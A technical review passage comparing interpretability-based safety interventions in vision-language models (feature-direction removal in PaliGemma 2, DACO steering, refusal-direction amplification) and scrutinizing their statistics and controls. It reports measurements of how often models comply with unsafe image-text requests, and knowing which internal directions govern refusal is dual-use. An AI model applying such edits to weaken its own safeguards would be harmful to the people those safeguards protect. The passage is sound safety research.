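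$$y \cdot v = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, \qquad y - 2.2\,v = (2,\ 1 - 1.32,\ 2 - 1.76) = (2,\ -0.32,\ 0.24).$$

The dot product of the result with $v$ is $-0.192 + 0.192 = 0$, so nothing along $v$ remains.

They applied this projection at three points in every layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the state that the layer passes on. With 26 layers, that makes 78 projections for each text token. The projection covers every layer because later layers can write the same content again, which is the reason *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives for projecting a single direction out of all 80 layers of a language model. Applying it to the attention output as well keeps the MLP in the same layer from reading what the attention heads have just written.

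The intervention leaves image positions unchanged, so an attention head can still read $v$ at an image token and write that information to a text position along another direction. If the image tokens for a picture of a locked bicycle have a strong component along $v$, the intervention keeps $v$ out of the text positions but may not keep out the information it carries.

### Why this is more than switching off a feature

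Interpretability researchers often mean something milder by ablating an SAE feature. They set the feature's activation to zero and leave everything else alone. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to subtracting the activation times the decoder direction from the residual stream:

$$y \leftarrow y - h_f\,v.$$

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses the same definition, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) extends it to sets of features by subtracting the sum of their contributions at one layer.

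Suppose that the SAE gives the feature an activation of 1.5 on the vector from the example above. Zeroing the feature gives

$$(2, 1, 2) - 1.5\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2,\ 0.1,\ 0.8).$$

This vector still has a length of $0.06 + 0.64 = 0.7$ along $v$. The projection removed 2.2 but zeroing removed 1.5, because the encoder computes the activation with its own weights, bias and threshold rather than just taking the dot product with the decoder direction.

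The remaining 0.7 may belong to other features. A dictionary's 16,384 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in 2,304 dimensions, so many overlap. Suppose the 0.8 in the third coordinate comes from a second feature with direction $(0, 0, 1)$. Zeroing the first feature leaves that feature's contribution unchanged, but the projection changes it from $(0, 0, 0.8)$ to $(0, -0.384, 0.288)$, which is 40% shorter and points in a different direction. If the second feature helps the model read signs, the projection may make the model worse at reading them.

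The difference is largest on tokens where the feature is off. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, but the projection still edits the state. For example, the dot product of $y = (2, -1, -0.5)$ with $v$ is $-1$, so the projection gives $(2, -0.4, 0.3)$. Because the state had a negative component along $v$, removing that component added one unit of $v$.

A feature is often inactive at some tokens. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in text models where zeroing a feature had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the feature never fired at the final token, so zeroing acted only through earlier tokens. A projection at every position would also have edited the final token.

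Batra and colleagues take the direction from the SAE of one layer, but their projection removes it from the text positions in all 26 layers of the backbone. For a feature found in layer 21, that includes the earlier layers, where the same direction might represent something else. The operation therefore changes considerably more than switching off one SAE feature at one layer would. It uses only the direction from the SAE, not the encoder, which determines when the feature is active.

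So if a projection makes answers safer, the model was relying on that direction somewhere, but not necessarily on the feature in the layer where the researchers found it. The extra strength also adds risk, because zero may be an unusual value for the state along $v$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that projection can produce a meaningless state and cause nonsense output.

### Testing the selection rule on spatial questions

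Batra and colleagues tested their filters on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), not on a safety task. In VSR, the model sees a picture and a statement such as "the cup is left of the plate" and decides whether the statement is true. Steiner and colleagues report that PaliGemma 2 3B, after fine-tuning on this task, gets 75% to 82% right depending on the data split, while guessing would get about half.

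They scored each spatial feature on the VSR items that activated it most and checked for side effects with yes/no questions from VQAv2. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Selection rule | Spatial task | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Firing difference alone | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Firing difference and visual energy | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Firing difference and neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
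| Firing difference, visual energy and rotation | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing the features chosen by firing alone damaged the model in general, as the VQAv2 column shows. On yes/no questions, a fall of 26 points from, say, 80% leaves the model close to guessing, and a model that is guessing also does badly on spatial questions. Without the VQAv2 check, choosing features by firing alone would have looked better than the full pipeline, because it caused the largest drop in spatial accuracy.

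The rotation filter seems to prevent the damage, since VQAv2 scores fell by more than 24 points under all three rules that selected features by firing but left out rotation. One guess is that the directions the model needs for almost everything are also the ones that multimodal training left in place, which would explain why filtering for rotation also protects general ability.

The jump from −1.0 to −12.3 in the last two rows is harder to explain. The −12.3 is probably the average of the ten features in the paper's main results for PaliGemma 2, which the paper ranks by how much their removal hurts accuracy. In that case, it describes the strongest features that the pipeline finds, and a typical candidate probably has a much smaller effect. The only difference between the two rules is the neutral-prompt filter, which about 60% of spatial candidates pass. If −1.0 were the average over all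 candidates before the filter, and those that pass averaged −12.3, then removing one of the other 40% would, implausibly, have to raise accuracy by about 16 points on average.

The ten random features had no such advantage, because Batra and colleagues drew them from the same layers without ranking them by effect. The random features were also tested on the items chosen for the spatial features, not on those where the random features were most active. So the comparison favors the pipeline, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The random features' effects ranged from −2.0 to +1.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If such effects follow a bell curve, the ten most harmful out of 1,400 random features would average about −3, still far from −12.3.

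A stricter control would use features that fire as often as the selected ones. A random feature usually fires rarely, so removing it should have little effect whatever it represents. The VQAv2 results partly address this problem, because removing a frequently active direction with no special connection to spatial questions should have lowered performance on VQAv2 as well.

To check specificity more closely, Batra and colleagues also measured accuracy on VSR statements about non-spatial relations, such as whether a person wears a hat, after removing each spatial feature. In PaliGemma 2, no removal changed this accuracy by more than 1.6 points, while accuracy on the spatial items fell by 7 to 31 points. This is good evidence that the directions matter for spatial questions in particular, but not that the feature labeled "behind" is only about "behind", since removing it might hurt "left of"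 just as much.

The corresponding figures for LLaVA-MORE are less certain. All ten features in that table also appear in the earlier paper with identical numbers, but the two papers describe the control differently. Naghashyar and colleagues say it came from removing random features in the same layer, while Batra and colleagues say it came from removing the same feature and testing non-spatial relations. At most one of these descriptions can be right, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the PaliGemma 2 results. The earlier paper also says the feature was removed at its own layer and doesn't mention the other layers.

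Batra and colleagues also tested whether they needed the text model's dictionary. They trained an SAE from scratch on LLaVA-MORE, and its top ten spatial features had almost no effect on accuracy. They conclude that ordinary SAE training doesn't recover the features that matter.

The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that ranking features by odds ratio failed on this dictionary. The top features all fired on every sample, so they tied, and the ten that Batra and colleagues removed came from that tied group. Useful spatial features could have been elsewhere in the same dictionary. The comparison may also have changed more than the initialization. The main text says that nothing else differed, but the appendix says that the from-scratch SAEs learned to reconstruct image positions as well as text positions.

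In the last spatial test, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2's pretrained checkpoint, which has the image encoder and projector but lacks the later instruction tuning. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points on average, compared with 12.3 in the tuned model. For "behind" and "facing", removal slightly raised accuracy in the pretrained model but lowered it by 7 to 8 points in the tuned one. Batra and colleagues take this as a sign that the later training introduced these spatial behaviors. But if the pretrained model was already near chance on these questions, it had less accuracy to lose, which could explain part of the difference.

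## What removing one feature did to attack success in PaliGemma 2

Batra and colleagues tested safety by giving PaliGemma 2 the unsafe image-text requests in VLSBench. They removed one feature's direction at a time and measured how often the model still complied. Its language backbone was Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, judged whether each answer engaged with the unsafe action. It was given the request, the image, the answer and a written reason why the request is unsafe.

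Giving the judge the image and the reason is sensible, because most of the danger in VLSBench can't be detected from the text alone. But Hu and colleagues scored their models with GPT-4o and a different prompt, so the attack success rates in the two papers aren't comparable. The paper that used the Qwen judge also doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with human labels.

### The six reported features

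Batra and colleagues report one "top" feature for each of the six VLSBench categories. The columns after the feature's number show how removing it changed attack success, accuracy on yes/no questions from VQAv2, and unsafe answers on a benign control set. The odds ratio compares how often the feature fires on unsafe requests with how often it fires on ordinary ones.

| Category | Layer | Feature | Attack success | VQAv2 | Benign control | Odds ratio |
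|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 21 | 12020 | −28.14 | +0.90 | +1.00 | 8.12 |
| Erotic | 23 | 13965 | −26.59 | −0.70 | 0.00 | 9.35 |
| Privacy | 17 | 3967 | −25.99 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 4.15 |
| Violent | 13 | 5205 | −24.43 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 5.66 |
| Hate | 9 | 9066 | −21.08 | −0.80 | +1.00 | 5.06 |
| Illegal activity | 7 | 5567 | −17.96 | +0.70 | 0.00 | 8.17 |

The six falls in attack success average 24.0, which matches the 24% in the paper's abstract. Neither control moved by more than one point for any feature, and Batra and colleagues conclude that the removals target unsafe behavior and don't just make the model worse.

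The paper doesn't give the attack success rate before removal, so it's hard to tell how safe the model became. A 28-point fall on self-harm would leave 62% of those requests with unsafe answers if the rate started at 90%, but only 12% if it started at 40%. The paper also doesn't specify whether the figures are percentage points or relative changes, but they are probably points, as in its accuracy tables.

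According to Hu and colleagues, VLSBench has 590 violent items, 539 on illegal activity, 370 on self-harm, 343 erotic, 269 on hate and 130 on privacy. None of the six reported falls in attack success matches a whole number of items at these sizes. The fall for self-harm was reported as 28.14, but 104 items out of 370 would be 28.11 points and 105 would be 28.38. So Batra and colleagues probably scored a subset, reported relative changes, or averaged several answers per item. If every item had one yes/no verdict, no sample smaller than 135 could produce 28.14, even with some intermediate rounding, so the self-harm result probably doesn't rest on a few dozen requests.

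Attack success also generally fell more when the removed feature came from a later layer. The two largest falls came from removing features from layers 21 and 23, and the falls then shrank steadily down to layer 7. Six features are too few to establish a pattern, particularly one noticed after the fact. One possible explanation is that directions from late layers are closer to the model's choice of words, so removing them changes what it writes more directly. In that case, some of the fall could come from changes in how the model phrases its answers, with little change in whether it detects the danger.

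The category names may also be misleading. A feature is called "self-harm" because it fires more often on VLSBench's self-harm requests than on ordinary questions. Batra and colleagues have a language model describe each feature from the examples that activate it most, but those examples come from VQAv2 and the spatial benchmark, where unsafe requests should be rare. They also report only one attack success figure per feature, not a figure for each category of request. If removing the self-harm feature lowered attack success by 28 points on privacy and hate requests too, then either the feature is not specific to self-harm or removing it disturbs the model generally.

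### The best feature and the average candidate

Removing a single candidate safety feature lowered attack success by 9.67 on average across all 1,061 candidates, less than half the average drop of 24 for the six in the table. The 24 estimates how far attack success falls if someone tests every candidate and keeps the best one for each category, while 9.67 is the expected drop for a candidate picked without testing. The lower figure is more informative for judging how well the filters find safety features. The 24 matters more to someone who wants one working intervention, as long as the effect holds on new requests.

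The average is arguably the stranger result, because the effects of removing individual features can't simply add up. If a thousand features each separately accounted for about 10 points of attack success, removing ten of them would reduce any model's attack success to zero. The directions may overlap, so that each removal takes out some of the same content. Or the model may be easy to disturb, so that removing almost any frequently active direction changes many of its answers.

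Disturbance alone lowers attack success when the starting rate is high, because there are more unsafe answers to change than safe ones. Suppose the model starts at rate $a$ and a removal flips each verdict with probability $r$, regardless of which way it was. The rate then changes by

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)\,r - a = -r\,(2a - 1).$$

With $a = 80\%$, flipping 16% of the verdicts at random produces a fall of 9.6 points, almost exactly the reported average. The starting rate and the flips are assumptions, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows how little it might take. A fall of 24 points would need 40% of the verdicts to flip, which is much harder to put down to aimless disturbance. (From a 93% start, the corresponding figures are 11% and 28%.)

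Removing random features on the same requests would test this directly. Batra and colleagues report such a control only for spatial questions, where it changed accuracy by half a point on average. This is some reassurance, but the spatial questions only require the model to judge whether a statement is true. VLSBench answers are open-ended, so changing one early word can change the rest of the answer. Here too, the random features should fire about as often as the candidates.

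How the "top" features were chosen also matters, and Batra and colleagues don't fully explain it. It seems more likely that they measured every candidate's effect and reported the largest fall in each category than that they ranked features by odds ratio. Across the six features, the correlation between odds ratio and the fall in attack success is only about 0.08, so features chosen by odds ratio should have landed near the average of 9.67, but all six did much better. The paper mentions no separate set of requests for checking the selected features.

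Picking the largest of many noisy estimates inflates the result, because the winner is usually a good feature that also got lucky. The following calculation is illustrative. Assume that each category had 177 candidates (1,061 divided by six), that their true falls follow a bell curve with mean $\mu = 9.67$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and that measurement adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of 177 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The best measured fall will then be about

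$$\mu + 2.7\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

while the true fall for that same feature will average

$$\mu + 2.7\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

The noise depends on the number of requests. Suppose a typical removal changes 15% of answers from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe. The standard error of the change is then $\sqrt{0.19/n}$ for $n$ requests, which gives these values in percentage points.

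| Requests per category | Noise in one estimate | Best measured fall if all candidates were equally good | True fall behind a measured 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 3.8 | 20 | 17 |
| 370 | 2.3 | 16 | 21 |

So even if no candidate were better than any other, the best of 177 would appear to lower attack success by 16 to 20 points. The reported reduction of 24 points is above that range, which suggests that some candidates are better than others. Under these assumptions, the average reduction on new requests would probably be closer to 17 to 21 points.

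The calculation may overstate the problem. All candidates are tested on the same requests, so part of the noise shifts every estimate together and doesn't affect which candidate ranks highest. The paper also doesn't report how the 1,061 candidates are divided among the categories. Choosing the features on half of the requests and reporting their effects on the other half would be an easy fix.

### What the controls could detect

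The VQAv2 changes are all multiples of 0.1 points, which suggests that the control had about 1,000 questions. If removing a feature randomly switched 30 of those answers between right and wrong, the score would typically change by about half a point. The reported changes, from −0.8 to +0.9, therefore look like noise. A real loss of about a point from removing a single feature could easily go unnoticed.

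The average over all 1,061 candidates was −0.03, which is better evidence that the typical removal barely changes yes/no accuracy. The average doesn't cover longer answers, which VLSBench requires.

Batra and colleagues used a much smaller benign control of 100 items (76 tasks for an embodied assistant and 24 chat questions) from the safe half of MSSBench. PaliGemma 2 gave almost no unsafe answers to these items before any removal, so a change of +1.00 means one additional unsafe verdict.

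Zero unsafe answers in 100 doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{100}$, and this stays above 5% until

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 3\%.$$

The four results in the table with no unsafe verdicts are thus compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. For the two features with one unsafe verdict, the same kind of bound is just under 5%, assuming there were none before removal. The chat questions most resemble VLSBench, but zero unsafe verdicts in 24 only rules out rates above about 12%.

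Across all candidate features, the rate of unsafe verdicts on the benign control rose by 0.41 points on average, or roughly 435 extra unsafe verdicts in 106,100 trials. This increase is small and may not be a real effect. The starting rate was near zero, so noise in the judge's verdicts could only push the average up. The paper doesn't report whether the extra verdicts are spread over many features or come from a few that badly disrupt the model.

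More importantly, there was little reason to expect that removing an "unsafe" feature would cause unsafe answers to harmless requests. Over-refusal is the more obvious risk, and this control can't detect it. Batra and colleagues could estimate it by rerunning the same 100 items and counting how many answers help the user.

### Removals that broke the model

Batra and colleagues report in their limitations section that removing a minority of the safety candidates causes generation collapse "rather than refusal", and that they need a filter afterwards to exclude these features. They don't say how many there are or what rule the filter uses.

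Both omissions matter because garbled answers would normally count as safe. A feature whose removal garbles every answer would bring attack success to zero and rank first by effect. Which features the paper reports therefore depends on how strict the filter is. A strict filter would exclude any feature whose removal garbles even a few answers, while a loose one might keep a feature whose removal garbles one answer in five. Garbling at that rate could account for most of a 24-point fall in attack success.

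The average may also include features whose removal made the model collapse. The paper reports the mean over all 1,061 candidates that passed the selection filters, before any check for collapse. If, for example, 5% of the removals broke the model completely and cut attack success from 80% to zero, they alone would contribute 4 of the 9.67 points.

If just 1% of the single-feature removals, about 11, had reduced yes/no accuracy on the VQAv2 control from 80% to guessing, average accuracy would have fallen by at least 0.3 points unless other removals raised it. The reported average change is −0.03. There may be only one or two features whose removal makes the model collapse, or Batra and colleagues may have left those features out of this average. Or a model may be able to answer "yes" or "no" correctly even after it loses the ability to write a coherent paragraph, in which case the stable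 VQAv2 scores do almost nothing to rule out the failure that the limitations section describes.

The paper reports no refusal rates, and PaliGemma 2 had little refusal training, so it is unclear whether the other removals made the model refuse, as the phrase "rather than refusal" suggests. Attack success would also fall if the model described the bicycle instead of explaining how to remove its lock.

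A model can score low in this way without any intervention, as CogVLM did on FigStep. *MSTS* (2025) tested vision-language models on 400 prompts whose unsafe meaning appears only when text and image are combined. It found that some models were "safe by accident" because they failed to understand even simple prompts. A small disturbance might be enough to make a small model like PaliGemma 2 misread requests that it previously understood. Reading a few hundred answers from before and after each of the six removals would probably be more informative than any further statistics on the existing scores.

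### Whether the features respond to the danger in the picture

In the image-swap test, replacing the image with another from the same set reduced the safety features' activation by 4.2%, compared with 8.6% for random noise and 21.8% for plain grey. Batra and colleagues conclude that the features depend on image content, not just the prompt. They attribute the small effect of using another image from the same set to similarities between the replacement images and the originals.

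This explanation is reasonable for a feature that responds to alarming objects in general, but it fits less well with a feature that recognizes unsafe requests. In VLSBench the danger comes from the combination of image and question, so shuffling the images should remove it most of the time. For example, "How do I get this off?" is suspicious with a picture of a locked bicycle but only confusing with a picture of a bonfire. A feature that represented the joint meaning should therefore weaken a lot after shuffling, but these features kept about 96% of their activation.

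Replacing the image with grey reduced the safety features' activation by 13 points more than replacing it with noise. Neither replacement contains anything unsafe, so the two should have had similar effects if activation fell only because the unsafe content was gone. Spatial features showed the opposite order, losing 13.2% with noise and 8.3% with grey, although the paper describes the blank image as the most disruptive replacement throughout. The features seem to respond partly to general properties of the image, such as whether it has any texture, and the test can't separate this from a response to danger.

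Comparing each request with a matched harmless picture would be more informative. Researchers could use the image pairs in MSSBench to measure how much a feature's activation rises when only the danger changes.

Even if a feature's activation depended entirely on the image, removing the feature could lower attack success by removing information about the text along the feature's direction, because the removal also edits positions where the feature is inactive. One could check this by replacing each image with a written description and removing the same direction. If attack success fell just as much, the direction would represent unsafe content in general, whether it came from the image or the text. The test would need its own baseline, since *MSTS* found that models are safer with text-only versions of its prompts.

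A feature that represents unsafe content from any source could still be a good target for an intervention. But such a feature would weaken the claim that comparing the text model with the vision-language model finds safety features that multimodal training changed.

### One small model

Batra and colleagues tested spatial features in three vision-language models, but ran the safety experiment only on PaliGemma 2. OX-PIXL's ICML 2026 conference abstract covers two model families, and the current paper adds InternVL3.5. Both give 24% as the main safety figure, since InternVL3.5 added no safety results. The safety experiment also lacks several checks that the group ran for spatial questions.

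| Check reported in the paper | Spatial questions | Reading text in images | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random features | Yes | No | No |
| Removing the same features before instruction tuning | Yes | No | No |
| Adding the direction to steer the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing a second vision-language model | Yes | No | No |

The steering check would be especially helpful. On spatial questions, adding a single feature's direction to the pretrained model raised accuracy by 2.6 points on average. Breaking a model doesn't make it better at giving unsafe advice, so if adding the self-harm direction made PaliGemma 2 engage with more unsafe requests, it would be much harder to attribute the removal results to disturbance or collapse.

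In the spatial experiment, Batra and colleagues estimated that the same directions had roughly three times as large an effect after instruction tuning as before it. If repeating the safety removals on the model before instruction tuning showed a similar difference, that would suggest that the tuning made the model rely on these directions, although differences in starting attack success could produce the same pattern.

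The result may not carry over well to current assistants, mainly because PaliGemma 2 lacks their refusal training. Removing a feature in the same way from an assistant with that training could just as easily raise attack success.

There may also be much less room for improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a safety rate of 95% in Hu and colleagues' 2024 tests, so an intervention could have raised it by at most 5 points. For a model like that, the interesting questions would be whether removing a feature makes the model less safe and whether it reduces unnecessary refusals.

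A larger model may have more redundant ways to represent a concept, so removing one direction may have less effect. Its features may also overlap less, so removing one may have fewer side effects. The experiment covers only one model size, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Independent researchers can check the PaliGemma 2 results without training their own dictionaries, because OX-PIXL released trained ones for all 26 layers of PaliGemma 2 and all 32 layers of LLaVA-MORE. The paper also gives the layer and number of each of the six safety features. To repeat the self-harm removal, a researcher would load the dictionary for layer 21, take the decoder direction of feature 12020, project it out at the text positions and run VLSBench. Doing the same with a few dozen random directions, and having people read the answers, would fill the largest gaps in the evidence.

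Extending the test to other models takes more work but looks feasible. The released LLaVA-MORE dictionaries would allow a safety experiment on an 8-billion-parameter backbone. For InternVL3.5-2B, Batra and colleagues started from Qwen-Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, and found spatial features with the same procedure, so the approach can also start from a third set of text dictionaries. The candidate list for that model was less complete because they ran the neutral-prompt filter on a sample of 400 of the 28,955 features and extrapolated to about 2,800. A safety test on InternVL3.5-2B would first require finishing this step for unsafe requests.

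## Experiments that change many features or one dense direction

Removing the best single feature lowered attack success in PaliGemma 2 by 28 points. Other researchers have changed groups of features at once or used a dense direction, which is a vector computed directly from the model's internal states without a feature dictionary. Most of their models are larger than PaliGemma 2 and do refuse some requests before any intervention. Some of these experiments also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, which Batra and colleagues didn't do.

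### DACO: suppressing one group of features and strengthening another

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, started from concepts instead of features. Their method, DACO, takes 15,661 concept names from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each concept, they searched a public collection of captioned web images for 50 pairs in which both the caption and the picture fit the concept, and 50 that fit it badly. This used more than 400,000 caption-image pairs in total. The vector for concept $c$ is the difference between the model's average states on the two sets, measured at the last input token:

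$$d_c = \mathbb{E}_{\text{fits } c}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{does not fit } c}[z].$$

A larger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then rated how well each concept fits two descriptions, "undesirable, needs removal" and "desirable, needs preservation". Its instructions include worked examples, one scoring "weapon" at 0.98 for removal and another scoring "refusal" at 0.99 for preservation.

Next, Luo and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 15 to 19 of the language backbone, using the concept vectors as the starting decoder directions. They averaged the vectors of the top-ranked undesirable concepts and labeled an SAE feature undesirable if its direction lay within about 27 degrees of that average (a cosine distance of 0.11). They labeled desirable features in the same way. During the first 50 tokens of an answer, DACO changes the state at each of the five layers to

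$$\hat{z} = z - \sum_{i \in \text{undesirable}} h_i(z)\,v_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{desirable}} v_i, \qquad \gamma = 0.7.$$

The first sum is ordinary zeroing, so it changes nothing when the undesirable features are inactive. The second adds the same vector for every request, harmful or not, so DACO is only partly a removal experiment. If the desirable group includes features close to "refusal", some of the safety gain comes from pushing the model towards refusal on every request.

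Luo and colleagues compared DACO with two simpler methods that use the same concept vectors. Activation addition adds the ten most desirable vectors and subtracts the ten most undesirable ones, each at a fixed strength of 0.7. Oblique projection writes the state as a combination of a few concept vectors and subtracts only the undesirable part.

Oblique projection can preserve harmless concepts better than the orthogonal projection that Batra and colleagues used. Suppose a harmful concept has the direction $a = (1, 0)$, a harmless one has $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the state is their sum, $(1.8, 0.6)$. Orthogonal projection removes everything along $a$ and leaves $(0, 0.6)$, so the harmless concept loses 40% of its length. Oblique projection subtracts only $a$ and leaves $(0.8, 0.6)$, which is exactly $b$. In practice, the method has to estimate the split among thousands of overlapping vectors,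 so the separation won't be exact.

The safety scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. "R" and "Q" are two automatic judges, RoBERTa-SafeEdit and Qwen3Guard.

| Model | Method | MM-SafetyBench, R | MM-SafetyBench, Q | JailBreakV-28K, R | JailBreakV-28K, Q | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No steering | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.564 | 0.543 | 0.546 |
| | Activation addition | 0.653 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.675 | 0.441 |
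| | Oblique projection | 0.771 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.752 | 0.496 |
| | DACO | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.903 | 0.841 | 0.521 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | No steering | 0.715 | 0.669 | 0.303 | 0.203 | 0.346 |
| | Activation addition | 0.944 | 0.988 | 0.783 | 0.559 | 0.292 |
| | Oblique projection | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.811 | 0.690 | 0.326 |
| | DACO | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.885 | 0.803 | 0.331 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | No steering | 0.472 | 0.719 | 0.730 | 0.649 | 0.663 |
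| | Activation addition | 0.809 | 0.929 | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.532 |
| | Oblique projection | 0.956 | 0.983 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.595 |
| | DACO | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.620 |

DACO has the highest safety score in every column and loses the least on MMMU, between 1.5 and 4.3 points. Activation addition loses 5 to 13 points. It also makes the writing less fluent. On Qwen, it lowered an automatic fluency score from 0.917 to 0.691, while DACO lowered it to 0.905.

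DACO's sample answers also contain errors. In one that the paper presents as safe, the steered model outputs "I always don't think that is just a joke" before refusing to give military advice. Luo and colleagues report scores close to the original model's on MM-Vet, which grades open-ended answers, so such errors are probably limited on ordinary questions.

### How much the result depends on the judge

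Before steering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 0.442 on MM-SafetyBench under one judge and 0.652 under the other. After DACO, it scores 0.990 and 0.984. The gain is therefore 55 points under the first judge and 33 under the second, and almost all of this difference comes from the starting scores.

Which unsteered model scores as safest also depends on the judge. LLaVA-1.6 is about 24 points ahead of InternVL3.5 under RoBERTa-SafeEdit but 5 points behind it under Qwen3Guard.

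The judges disagree mostly on requests where what counts as unsafe is debatable. In MM-SafetyBench's categories for political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions, their scores for unsteered Qwen differ by 36 points on average. On health advice, the score is 0.437 with RoBERTa-SafeEdit and 0.928 with Qwen3Guard. In the other eight categories, Qwen3Guard's scores are 10 points higher on average.

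The two judges mostly agree on illegal activity, where DACO raised the score from 0.343 to 0.998 under one judge and from 0.272 to 0.980 under the other. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the average over all categories, though neither score rules out answers that are safe only because they are vague or off-topic.

### Changing more features

None of these experiments plots attack success against the number of features changed. Luo and colleagues came closest by varying the cosine distance cutoff for labeling features. Loosening it from 0.05 to 0.11 included more features and made answers to JailBreakV safer. Loosening it further worsened both safety and MMMU scores, which they attribute to features unrelated to the task. Increasing $\gamma$, the strength of the desirable features, made answers safer but lowered MMMU scores.

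Changing more features is therefore not always better, even for safety. But the threshold applies to both groups, so loosening it removes more undesirable features and adds more desirable ones at the same time. Varying the removals with $\gamma$ set to zero would be more informative. The tests also used JailBreakV and MMMU, which appear in the final results, so the reported scores may slightly overstate the method's performance.

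DACO's results also complicate Batra and colleagues' claim that SAEs trained from scratch miss the features that matter. With a TopK SAE that Luo and colleagues trained from random starting directions, DACO raised Qwen's JailBreakV score from 0.543 to 0.822, compared with 0.841 for an SAE that started from the concept vectors. Luo and colleagues chose features by their direction rather than by how often they fired, so the selection rule may matter more than the starting point, though the two studies used different tasks and models.

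DACO doesn't seem to cause many more refusals. The refusal rates on MOSSBench, the set of 300 harmless requests that look risky, were as follows.

| Method | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|
| No steering | 9% |
| DACO | 11% |
| Oblique projection | 12% |
| Activation addition | 18% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 22% |

The increase from 9% to 11% is about six requests and could easily be noise, but the doubling under activation addition probably isn't. A refusal rate also misses milder forms of excessive caution. In one example, a user asks for a family beach advertisement based on an image that contains cigarettes. The model steered with DACO writes the advertisement, but first reminds the user that smoking is harmful.

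When Luo and colleagues built the concept vectors from text alone, DACO's JailBreakV score with RoBERTa-SafeEdit fell from 0.903 to 0.848. The unsteered score was 0.564, so the text-only vectors still produced about five sixths of the gain. This is not very surprising, because most attacks in JailBreakV are in the text, but it leaves open how well a safety direction learned only from text works on pictures.

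### Using a text refusal direction on images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested this directly. They gave each vision-language model 100 harmful and 100 ordinary text instructions, and kept the harmful ones it refused and the ordinary ones it answered. The refusal direction $d$ is the difference between the model's average states on the two sets, scaled to length 1. They then asked the model to caption pictures while amplifying whatever part of its state already lay along $d$:

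$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d.$$

This intervention multiplies the component along $d$ by $1 + \alpha$. The images came from ViSU, a set of 5,000 matched safe and unsafe pairs. An answer counted as a refusal if it matched a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

At $\alpha = 1$, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones in the great majority of layers, so the text direction carries over to images. Refusal of unsafe images peaked at layer 31 in Gemma 3, layer 16 in Qwen3-VL and layer 19 in InternVL3.5. But the choice of layer matters a lot, since steering at layer 10 of Gemma 3 made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images.

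D'Incà and colleagues then increased $\alpha$ up to 3 at the best layer for each model. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 refused more unsafe images, but also more safe ones. Gemma 3 refused fewer safe images than the other two, but its safety was already getting worse at $\alpha = 2$. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, declined at high values of $\alpha$.

Over-refusal rises with strength. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model refuses when the component along $d$ reaches 12, and that this component starts at 6 for an unsafe picture and 4 for a safe one. Increasing the component by 6 makes the model refuse only the unsafe picture, but increasing it by 8 makes the model refuse both.

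| Strength $\alpha$ | Unsafe picture | Safe picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | Answers both |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | Refuses only the unsafe one |
| 2 | 18 | 12 | Refuses both |

Amplification has a useful range of strengths between 1 and 2, but a high enough strength will push any safe picture with a positive component past the refusal threshold. Amplification moves a safe picture with a negative component away from refusal at every strength.

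In the real models, safe pictures often have a positive component along the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures shift the state along this direction regardless of their content. In Gemma 3, safe and unsafe pictures had almost the same alignment with it. The direction came from text-only prompts, so its construction did not separate it from the general difference between inputs with and without a picture.

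Their correction estimates this shared shift from randomly colored images, which contain no objects or scenes, and subtracts it before measuring the component along $d$. In the example above, subtracting a shared shift of 5 leaves the unsafe picture at +1 and the safe one at −1. The full method, called MARS, steers only when the corrected component is positive. It also chooses one layer for each model using text data alone and sets the steering strength automatically.

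The length of the push equals the distance from the current state to the nearer of two averages, one for refused and one for accepted text instructions. The size of the component along $d$ cancels out of the formula, so an image whose component is barely above zero still gets a full push. This may explain some of the remaining refusals of safe images.

The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe ViSU images that each model refused. The third column shows results for MARS without the correction for the shared shift.

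| Model | No steering (safe / unsafe) | MARS without correction | Full MARS | MMMU before and after full MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
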